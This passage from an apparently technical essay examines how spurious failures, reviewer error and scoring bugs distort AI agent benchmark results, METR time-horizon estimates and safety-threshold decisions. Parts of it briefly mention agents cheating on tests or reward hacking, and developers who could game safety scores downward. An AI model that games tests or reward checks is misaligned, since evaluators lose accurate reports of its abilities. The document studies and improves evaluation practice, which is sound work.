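The formula estimates how many failures were spurious, but it can't identify them. The two calculations above need only the total, but an evaluator who wants to rerun the affected runs or exclude them task by task has to know which ones they are. A total can be fairly accurate despite many individual mistakes, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an AI judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue made 24 errors, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, which changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

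The evaluator also has to measure the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, usually by comparing the reviewer's labels with more careful ones. Suppose the figures of 0.8 and 0.9 came from 50 failures known to be spurious and 50 known to be real. The spurious share would then be between about 45% and 69%, according to the variance formula from Edwards and colleagues. The success rate after excluding spurious failures could be anywhere from 55% to 68%, even though the reviewer read every failure.

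The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity sum to little more than 1. The reviewer is then almost as likely to call a failure spurious when it is real as when it is spurious, so the labels contain little information. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction's small denominator can make confidence intervals much wider.

Too few validation cases can make a corrected rate unreliable even if the reviewer is good. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points. In the study of recommended titles, specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three human labels, and three of the catalogue's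 four corrected rates fell below zero. The researchers kept the uncorrected rates as their main result.

### How accurate reviewers are

Researchers more often measure whether two reviewers agree than whether either is right. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) asked people to judge independently whether an agent, outside conditions or both had caused a failure. Kappa was 0.71 for 150 failures reported on GitHub and 0.79 for 80 described in research papers. Agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, before the reviewers had settled how to treat borderline cases.

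At a kappa of 0.71, two reviewers who each labelled half of the 600 failures as spurious would disagree about 87 runs. Both would report the same corrected success rate under exclusion, but they would choose noticeably different runs to repeat.

Agreement can be much higher when the categories describe things a reviewer can see. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two people sorted 30 mistakes by AI judges into seven causes and agreed on 29, for a kappa of 0.957. The researchers attribute this to defining the categories by concrete behaviour. A reviewer can see that "the server returned an error", but to apply the category "a small amount of training would fix this", they have to predict the effect of training that nobody has done.

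AI reviewers can read far more transcripts than people, but their labels are less consistent. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified agents' failures in six kinds of task, and agreement between them ranged from a kappa of 0.23 to 0.64. These figures cover only failures that both models had marked as important, so they exclude disagreements about which failures mattered. Human experts resolved the conflicts.

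*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scanners with human labels. One scanner looked for tool failures, such as missing software or an inaccessible website.

| Model running the tool-failure scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.92 |

With Sonnet's figures, a scanner would flag 8% of transcripts if none had a tool failure and 17% if all of them did, which is too narrow a range to provide a useful estimate. GPT-5.4's figures look better, but the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.42 to 1.00. If GPT-5.4 labelled half of an agent's failures as spurious, the corrected share would be 62% at the central estimate of sensitivity and 44% at a sensitivity of 1.00. At 0.42 it would be 126%, which is impossible, so a sensitivity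 that low doesn't fit the other figures.

Mohl and colleagues suggest that the scanner made mistakes because commands often fail during ordinary work, and it lacked the context to identify which failures the benchmark's designers intended. For example, it flagged missing Python packages in CORE-Bench as a fault, although installing them is part of the task.

The human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The graders could see the scanners' output when they labelled the test transcripts, which may have biased them towards the same answers. The researchers warn that the graders may also have missed some faults.

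The share of a scanner's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common faults are. The results for GPT-5.4 imply that only about one in six flagged transcripts had a genuine tool failure, because such failures were rare in the test set. If 57% of the transcripts had contained one, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made about nine in ten flags correct. An evaluator therefore can't assume that flags will be as accurate on one benchmark as on another.

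Even a scanner's sensitivity and specificity may not carry over from one agent to another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction for AI judges, but reusing a judge's error rates for a new model assumes that the judge is equally accurate on that model's output. A scanner might detect a broken tool when one agent describes the problem at length, but miss it when another agent continues without mentioning it. The evaluator would then need separate error rates for each agent.

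Measuring those rates takes a lot of reading. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate of sensitivity needs about 100 confirmed faults, which means screening around 1,000 transcripts if one in ten has a fault. To find more faults with less reading, they aimed to check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and weighted the results by how many transcripts each group contained.

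The weighting matters because flagged transcripts are overrepresented in the sample. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of an agent's 600 failures. A person reads 25 flagged transcripts and finds 20 spurious failures, then reads 25 unflagged ones and finds five. Half of the sampled failures are spurious, but weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 200 × 80% + 400 × 20% = 240 spurious failures, or 40% of the 600.

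*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, another way to combine human and AI labels. It starts with the spurious share in the transcripts people have read, then adjusts it if the AI reviewer flags a larger or smaller share of the full set than of those transcripts. The size of the adjustment depends on how much it reduces the uncertainty. If the AI reviewer's labels are useless, the evaluator can rely almost entirely on the human ones. The method also avoids dividing by a number close to zero, which would make the estimate extreme.

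### Why reviewing only failures is misleading

Evaluators look for defects in failed runs, but a defect in a failed run may not have caused the failure. Suppose a harmless defect, such as an irrelevant warning message, appears in 400 of an agent's 1,000 runs. The success rate is 50% with or without the defect, so 200 of the runs with the defect succeed and 200 fail.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 500 of 1,000 runs, and 200 of the successes and 200 of the failures are defective. An evaluator who reads only the failures and deletes the 200 defective ones reports 500/800, or 62.5%. Deleting all 400 defective runs leaves 300 successes out of 600, which is the correct 50%. Counting the defective failures as successes would give 70%.

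To know whether the defect is harmless, the evaluator has to look for it in successful runs as well as failed ones. If it again appears in 200 failures but in only 50 successes, the agent succeeds in 20% of the defective runs and 60% of the others, so the defect probably does cause failures. The correct rate is then about 60%, provided the defect occurs at random. Deleting the defective failures still gives 62.5%, which is nearly right in this case but badly wrong in the case where the defect is harmless.

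METR, writing about its own work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, called excluding tasks after investigating only failed runs "a highly biased procedure". Rerunning only the failures creates a related problem because it gives the agent a second chance.

### When the errors are all in the successes

Checking successes can change the result much more than checking failures. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) rechecked 4,320 runs by four agents on 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%.

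The error came from how Chen's software used the benchmark's scoring function. To decide whether an agent had made the right changes to a shop's database, the function reset the database and carried out a reference solution. It returned the correct verdict but didn't restore the agent's version afterwards. Chen's software then scored each completed run a second time, when the database already contained the reference solution, so even an agent that had changed nothing could pass the database check.

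Chen couldn't repeat the original runs exactly, because the model provider offered no way to reproduce an agent's responses. But the logs contained every action the agents had taken, so Chen replayed those actions on a clean database to reconstruct the state each agent had left behind. To test the method, Chen compared the replay's tool responses with the 33,402 recorded in the logs, and all of them matched character for character. The replay also reproduced the original labels for 137 runs that had avoided the faulty scoring because they hit a step limit.

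In total, 1,244 runs changed from a success to a failure, and none changed the other way. An evaluator who reviewed only the 247 original failures would have found none of these errors, and excusing any of those failures as spurious would have raised the success rate even further above 94.3%.

The correction also affected the agents by different amounts.

| Agent | Original | After replay | Change (percentage points) |
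|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | about 64% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

DeepSeek's agent fell from first place to third. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was small enough to be due to chance, but after the correction it was clearly behind both Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max. Subtracting the average error of 29 points from every agent would not have changed the original order.

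The study shows how a scoring error can produce thousands of plausible results. It doesn't show that published τ-bench scores are too high, because the benchmark's own software uses the correct verdict and never scores the run again. Chen recommends two checks that take little effort: scoring the same completed run twice to see whether the verdict changes, and confirming that scoring leaves the agent's final state intact.

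### How an evaluator can steer the result

Some failures are hard to classify even after careful reading. Suppose that of the 600 failures in the earlier example, 200 are clearly spurious, 200 are clearly real and 200 are doubtful. Two evaluators can label every clear case correctly and still report different success rates. One who calls the doubtful failures real and excludes the spurious ones gets 400/800, or 50%. One who calls the doubtful failures spurious and counts all spurious failures as successes gets 800/1,000, or 80%.

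Developers may have reasons to want a high or a low success rate. On a test of a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, a high score could require costly precautions or delay a release, so the developer benefits from treating doubtful failures as real and doubtful successes as mistakes. On a benchmark that customers use to compare products, the developer benefits from excusing failures and still counting lucky successes. An outside evaluator can have preferences too, for example if a striking result would attract attention.

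An honest evaluator can still introduce this bias. Someone who expected a score of 70% and sees 50% may search the transcripts for bugs, but might not search after seeing 70%. Even if every bug found this way were genuine, the published scores would lean towards what the evaluator expected.

### METR's rule and its review checklist

METR's guidelines deal mainly with developers who want a low score. Researchers may not use their discretion to lower the total score by excluding or rerunning runs, and METR treats a significantly lower score after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming. Before an evaluator excludes a task on which the model scored well, METR also asks for specific evidence that the model has memorised a solution.

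A third party can check the work by reading the test transcripts. Each run that counts as a failure should have a summary of what happened and why the model failed. The failure should be a real failure or a tradeoff, and at least one of the following should be true:

- it didn't appear on the dev set;
- it is a real failure that the evaluators tried and failed to fix on the dev set;
- it is a tradeoff that they fixed on the dev set, but the fix didn't carry over to the test set;
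- it remained after they had dealt with the five biggest sources of failure.

The guidelines are worded more loosely. Read literally, they require a failure to meet only one of the two conditions, so a spurious failure could stay in the count just because it was new. METR presumably doesn't intend this, since it tells evaluators to fix every spurious failure that appears in the test.

This review would catch a developer who left obvious bugs in place to keep a score low. But it covers only runs that count as failures, so it wouldn't catch one who excused too many failures or overlooked faulty successes.

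METR's rule can also bias the estimate upwards. In the earlier example of a mistaken diagnosis, an agent succeeds 40% of the time and the evaluator reruns 25 of its 100 runs, chosen without regard to their results. An evaluator who always keeps the new overall score will report 40% on average, but one who keeps it only when it is higher than the old one will report about 41.4%. If the evaluator reruns all 100, this bias roughly doubles, to 2.8 points.

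The rule is less strict than this, because METR objects only to significant decreases. In the example, a drop of seven points or more would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so it would give an outside reviewer good reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove gaming.

A large drop in the score can also be a legitimate correction, as Chen's replay shows, and METR itself lowers scores when it counts cheating as failure. The rule can therefore give an unbiased estimate only if it lets reviewers correct clear errors in both directions and applies the same standard to doubtful cases whether they would raise or lower the score.

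Some upward bias may be worth accepting in a safety test, because the main worry is underestimating the model. The evaluator should then describe the result as deliberately cautious, so that readers don't mistake it for a best estimate. In a product benchmark, accepting the same bias would help a developer exaggerate the model's abilities, so a rule against using discretion to raise the score would make more sense.

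### Fixing the rules in advance

An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by writing down, before seeing any scores, which faults count as spurious, how to correct for them, how many successful and failed runs to review, and what to do with doubtful cases. Reviewers should ideally label transcripts without knowing the score or which model produced them, although the last few lines of a transcript often reveal whether the agent succeeded.

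Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) used such rules in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, which tested how consistently three models call software functions. Before the reported runs, they fixed a list of 150 tasks and recorded its hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the list. If they couldn't recover a result, they would drop that task from every repeated run. Malformed output counted as a failure by default. They also published a table of exclusions, which was empty.

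The rule on malformed output affected how the models compared. METR's guidelines list failure to follow simple formatting as a spurious failure, so another evaluator might have excused it. Malformed output accounted for 130 of the 1,500 main runs by the small Llama 3.1 8B model, but only 20 of those by the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Counting these runs as successes would have raised the small model's score by 8.7 percentage points and the larger one's by 1.3. Either rule could be sensible, depending on what the evaluator wants to estimate, but choosing between them after seeing the scores would have let the evaluator control the apparent gap between the two models.

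Setting rules in advance doesn't make reviewers more accurate, and a developer can still write biased rules, such as one that counts every tool error as the agent's fault. An outside evaluator therefore needs to approve the rules and check that the developer followed them.

The rules also cannot anticipate every fault. Few evaluators would have planned for the wrong password setting in the comparison of tool interfaces. When an unexpected fault like this appears, the evaluator can depart from the plan and record the reason, as Chen did for the replay study in a public log of deviations. Publishing the success rate under both the original and revised rules lets readers see how much the change affected it.

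## How corrections change time-horizon estimates

Correcting ten failures raises an agent's success rate by the same amount whether the tasks take people five minutes or five hours. A time horizon also depends on the length of the tasks, so ten corrections can raise or lower it.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon. For a task that takes a skilled person time t, METR assumes that an agent's probability p of success is

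p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from almost 1 on very short tasks to almost 0 on very long ones. Each agent has its own h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which is easier to see if we rewrite the formula in terms of odds:

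p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

Doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success if β is 1, but only divides them by about 1.4 if β is 0.5.

At the 80% time horizon the odds of success are 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β = 4 and solving for t gives

80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours if β is 1, but less than 40 minutes if β is 0.5.

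METR fits the curve by finding the h and β that make the agent's results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so those families don't dominate the fit.

This method is very sensitive to failures that the curve predicts are unlikely. The penalty for a failure is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of success. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50% and 6.9, ten times as much, when p is 99.9%. An agent that occasionally fails one-minute tasks therefore gets a flatter curve, because a flatter curve predicts less success on short tasks and so reduces the penalty for those failures.

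Flattening the curve also raises the success rates it predicts for very long tasks, and the test suite has few tasks long enough to check those predictions. METR's tasks all take less than about 30 hours, and only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

### When more successes lower the horizon

In March 2026, METR tested how much short tasks affected the time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured 50% horizon. METR replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success and refitted the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. METR did this to test the statistical model and wasn't claiming that all the failures were spurious.

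We can estimate the two slopes by rearranging the formula for the 80% horizon:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

Other figures in METR's analysis imply that the original 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which gives a slope of 1.386/ln(720/70), or about 0.59. The new horizons of 9 hours and 2 hours give a slope of 1.386/ln(540/120), or about 0.92. This slope would be slightly higher if the new 80% horizon was well over 2 hours. The table uses these approximate slopes to predict success rates.

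| Task length | Original results | Short-task failures replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

The old and new curves cross at a little over five hours. The new curve predicts more success on shorter tasks and less on longer ones, although Opus 4.6's results on the longer tasks hadn't changed.

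METR found a substantial drop in the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because that model was closest to the limit of the test suite. A hypothetical suite with only two task lengths, six minutes and 10 hours, shows why being near the limit matters. The curve fitted to the results has two adjustable numbers, so it can match both success rates exactly.

| Success on 6-minute tasks | Success on 10-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
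|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 5.7 hours | 0.9 hours |
| 99% | 40% | 6.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 95% | 55% | 14.0 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 99% | 55% | 12.3 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 95% | 65% | 34 hours | 2.2 hours |

If the agent completes 40% of the 10-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is between the length of the short tasks and 10 hours, and correcting spurious failures on the short tasks raises it. If the agent completes 55%, the horizon is beyond 10 hours, where the evaluator has no data and must extrapolate the curve. Correcting the short-task failures then lowers the horizon, because the curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

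Counting every spurious failure as a success therefore doesn't always give an upper bound on the time horizon. An evaluator who counts only the spurious failures on long tasks as successes could get a longer horizon than one who counts them all.

The problem disappears if the evaluator holds the slope fixed. A fitted logistic curve predicts the same weighted total of successes as the agent achieved, so if that total rises and the slope can't change, h has to rise.

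A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect to failures on short tasks. The fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. When METR removed the penalty's influence on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, even though no run had changed from a success to a failure.

The three-hour drop for Opus 4.6 is small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate. METR's confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Most of that uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite. The short-task result matters mainly because it shows that a correction meant to improve the estimate can move it in the wrong direction.

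### Faulty long tasks

Removing a faulty long task usually raises the 50% horizon, because agents have mostly failed it. Suppose about 15% of the runs on the 10-hour tasks in the example involve broken tasks that no agent can complete. Dropping those runs raises the success rate on the long tasks from 55% to 65%, and the 50% horizon rises from 14 hours to 34. The large increase is partly due to the example having only two task lengths, but estimates from a real suite with few long tasks are similarly sensitive.

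Removing tasks can raise or lower an agent's estimated time horizon, depending on how the agent did on those tasks. When METR left out the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. The drop came almost entirely from the five tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. On three of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in every run, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had succeeded in at most half.

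Scores like these could mean the model had memorised public solutions. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the successes were probably legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. For this model, removing a handful of tasks lowered the horizon by more than correcting every failure on short tasks did.

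Corrections that raise an agent's success rate on hard tasks can also lower its 80% horizon. In an earlier note on the method's limitations, METR points out that this can happen when an agent does better on tasks it completes about 20% of the time. The curve flattens to fit those results, and it then predicts less success on easier tasks.

Faulty tasks distort time horizons even more at higher success rates. If broken tasks and scoring errors limited every model to 98% success, METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far less than 1% of the labels wrong.

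### Allowing for unavoidable failures

Instead of correcting individual failures on short tasks, an evaluator can build a small failure rate into the curve. One of the alternatives METR tested multiplies the predicted success rate by a "reliability ceiling" of 0.995:

p = 0.995 × σ(β(log h − log t))

The model's predicted failure rate is now at least 1 in 200, however easy the task. A failure on the shortest task adds at most −ln(0.005), or 5.3, to the loss, whereas with the ordinary curve the amount it can add has no limit. As a result, a few careless mistakes or random crashes flatten the curve less.

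The ceiling assumes that these extra failures are equally likely on tasks of every length and for every model. That assumption is reasonable for a fault that occurs once per run, such as a failure to save the answer, but less so for a fault that can occur at any moment, because longer runs are more exposed to it. METR based the figure of 0.995 loosely on research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. METR says it didn't consider the exact value carefully.

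The ceiling changed Opus 4.6's estimates much less than replacing the failures had. The figures below are approximate because they were worked out backwards from percentage changes that METR published for a later adjustment.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
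| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours |

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, and here it treats a failed task the way that field treats a death. The ceiling may have had little effect because Opus 4.6 failed short tasks more often than once in 200 runs. A lower ceiling would have discounted more of those failures, but it could also have hidden a real tendency to make mistakes on easy tasks.

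METR also tried curves with thicker tails, methods less sensitive to improbable failures, and flexible curves with no fixed formula. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many raised their 80% horizons.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the agents' results on it from their results on the others. The shared slope gave the best predictions. The reliability ceiling did about as well as the standard curve, so this test gives little reason to choose between them.

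In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) independently analyzed METR's data from 26 models. They also found that a shared slope predicts better than separate ones, and they improved the predictions further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with task length. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

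Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs of a task are far from independent. All of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under the standard model. A broken task could cause this agreement, as could a task that is too hard for the agent. Both they and METR tried models that allow for this dependence. Under these models, eight failures on one easy task are much more likely than eight failures on eight different easy tasks, so a single broken task should flatten the curve less than under the standard model.

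### The January 2026 revision

METR corrected many of the tasks themselves in January 2026, when it released Time Horizon 1.1, the second version of its measurement. It removed 15 tasks, updated 53 and added 73, which increased the suite from 170 to 228. The removals and updates generally addressed confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let agents pass. These fixes would turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures.

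The estimates moved in both directions. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320 minutes. The horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Both GPT-4 estimates lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length is only weakly related to difficulty, so a modest change in the model's results could have caused this large percentage drop.

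These changes can't be attributed to the repairs alone. METR added more tasks than it repaired, and it thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. Of the 53 updated tasks, 26 had a new estimate of how long people take to complete them, which can change a time horizon even if the agent's results stay the same. METR also ran the models again, which introduced chance variation. It also switched from Vivaria, its own testing software, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect.

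For three models, METR measured the old and new suites with both kinds of software. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Moving from the old task suite to the new one raised o3's horizon by 23% under Vivaria and 53% under Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old suite but made almost no difference on the new one. METR compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on the old suite, where its horizon rose from 122 minutes under Vivaria to 164 under Inspect, a 34% increase that is three times as large as the total change for Opus 4.5.

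METR attributes most of the revision to the new suite and chance, and a relatively small share to the software. To isolate the effect of the repairs, an analyst could start with the 155 tasks that appear in both versions. Results on the 102 tasks that METR didn't update would show how much success rates vary when the tasks stay the same, and the analyst could then check whether results on the 53 updated tasks changed by more than that. The analyst would still need to keep the human times constant to separate changes in the agents' success from changes in task length.

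The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because older models' horizons mostly fell and newer ones' rose. But METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trends don't cover exactly the same models. The clearest improvement was in precision. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the old one, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

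### Errors in the human times

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when people fail a task. METR calculates a task's length from only the successful human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, as it explained in its note on the method's limitations. Excluding human runs has the same weakness as excluding agent runs. If someone gives up after six hours, that is evidence that the task is long, and dropping the attempt can make the task look shorter than it is.

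The pseudonymous analysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every horizon 40% too low doesn't change the doubling time, but it could put a particular model on the wrong side of a threshold.

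Random errors in the human times can push the estimate the other way. METR calculated that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models near the limit of the suite. This matters for the newest models because METR has human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks.

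METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon to between 6.8 and 7.9 hours under all four curves in the earlier table. The reduction is larger than in the short-task experiment with the standard curve, but METR considers it very uncertain. In some simulations the added error had no effect, and in others it more than doubled the horizon.

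### Current practice

A September 2026 copy of METR's results page lists no revision of the suite after January. The main later changes are the slope correction in March and a warning in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

After the test runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens and searches for successes the agent got by exploiting the test. METR flags suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff, and several people review the flagged runs before any scores are changed. The published procedure doesn't include a similar search for spurious failures at this stage, apart from the restarts and task fixes mentioned earlier.

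In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should reduce the influence of short-task failures if they bring a strong model's 50% horizon back within the range of the data. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not rise with length in the same way for longer tasks, and a straight-line fit wouldn't show the change.

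## How corrections have affected judgments about capability thresholds

When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, the model's estimated time horizon rose by 28%, and METR still judged the risk to be low. Whether a correction changes a safety decision depends on both its size and how close the original score was to the threshold.

### From a corrected score to a decision

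Suppose a developer has promised stronger precautions if an agent's success rate reaches 60%. In the earlier 100-run example, which had 40 successes and 30 spurious failures, repair and rerun gave a corrected rate of 52%. That is below the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 62% if the runs are independent, so the agent's long-run rate could be above 60%. With 200 runs in the same proportions, the interval would be about 45% to 59%, and the evaluator could be fairly confident that the rate is below the threshold.

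The interval allows for chance but not for later improvements from better elicitation or further training. In an example protocol from 2024, METR recommends adjusting the measured score for such improvements before comparing it with the threshold. If the developer expects them to add 10 percentage points, the corrected 52% becomes 62% and the precautions apply.

This safety margin can overlap with the correction. An evaluator might count refusals as successes because fine-tuning would remove them, then add 10 points for the effects of fine-tuning, which would count the same improvement twice. The improvement could also go uncounted if the evaluator expects the developer's margin to cover refusals and the developer assumes the evaluator has already corrected for them.

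### METR's 2024 rule

METR wrote the protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks without human help. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from 1–4 minutes up to 64–256 hours. The evaluator adds up the agent's average success rates at the seven levels to get a total, L, and converts it to a horizon in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

Raising the success rate at any one level by 10 percentage points multiplies H by 4^0.1, or about 1.15, whether the tasks at that level are short or long, so turning failures into successes always raises this score. With the curve METR adopted later, however, correcting failures on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon.

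The protocol also has a rule for uncertain results. Suppose a safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, but the 95% interval includes the threshold after one run of each task. The evaluator must then either keep rerunning all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold, or treat the model as above it.

Checking the interval repeatedly gives it more chances to fall below the threshold by luck. If a model is exactly at the threshold, a single 95% interval will fall entirely below it about 2.5% of the time. If an evaluator checks after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops as soon as the interval is entirely below the threshold, this will happen about 7% of the time. METR therefore requires a correction for early stopping, which in practice means a wider interval at each check.

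METR generally didn't ask for more than 95% confidence, because it thought most of the uncertainty would be about whether the threshold was in the right place. It suggested a higher standard for capabilities with a high chance of causing a catastrophe.

Repeating runs doesn't remove spurious failures, so the protocol also calls for someone to read the transcript of every run that scored less than full marks and check that the task, scoring, infrastructure or scaffold didn't cause the lost marks. If faults prevent even an ideal agent from completing more than 90% of the tasks, METR suggests rescaling the scores so that 90% becomes the maximum. This has the same effect as excluding the impossible tasks.

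METR didn't feel able to defend a full set of thresholds at the time. It offered one very cautious limit: a model with a horizon below one hour seemed unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even after a fourfold increase in scale. By November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was well over an hour on METR's newer measure, so a low score alone could no longer support that judgment.

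### The tipping point

The earlier tipping-point calculation works for any threshold. With N runs, s successes, q spurious failures and a threshold T, the decision changes when the imputed success rate r reaches

r* = (T·N − s) / q

In the 100-run example, a threshold of 60% puts the tipping point at (60 − 40)/30, or 67%. The developer must take precautions if at least 20 of the 30 affected runs would have succeeded without the fault. If the developer wants a 10-point safety margin, precautions are required once the corrected rate reaches 50%, and the tipping point falls to 33%.

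| Correction | Imputed success rate (r) | Corrected rate | Threshold of 60% | With a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 0% | 40% | Below | Below |
| Repair and rerun | 40% | 52% | Below | Above |
| Exclusion | 57% | 57% | Below | Above |
| Count as success | 100% | 70% | Above | Above |

Without the margin, only the most generous correction changes the decision. With it, only the raw rate stays below the threshold.

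The 12 successes in 30 reruns give a 95% interval for r of about 25% to 58%. The whole interval is below 67%, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that these 100 runs would not have reached the threshold even without the faults. But another 100 runs might have gone better, so the interval for the overall rate still includes 60%.

If the tipping point is above 100%, even counting every spurious failure as a success would leave the score below the threshold. If it is zero or less, the raw rate already meets the threshold. In either case, the evaluator can skip the reruns for this decision.

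The same calculation works with the 2024 horizon score. Suppose an agent's success rates are 100%, 90%, 60% and 30% at the first four levels and 0% at all higher levels. Then L is 2.8 and H is about 49 minutes. A horizon of one hour requires an L of about 2.95, so the agent needs roughly 15 more percentage points at some level. If 30% of its runs on the 1–4 hour tasks failed spuriously, the tipping point is about 51%.

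### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR had about two weeks to test GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Eight days after first getting access, it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally repeat its evaluations. The published figures come from after that date, except for results from an early version of the model. METR in effect reran the whole evaluation, but it doesn't compare the results before and after, so the effect of the bug is unknown.

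METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It then checked how much the estimate depended on faulty tasks and on reward hacks, runs where the agent appeared to succeed by cheating.

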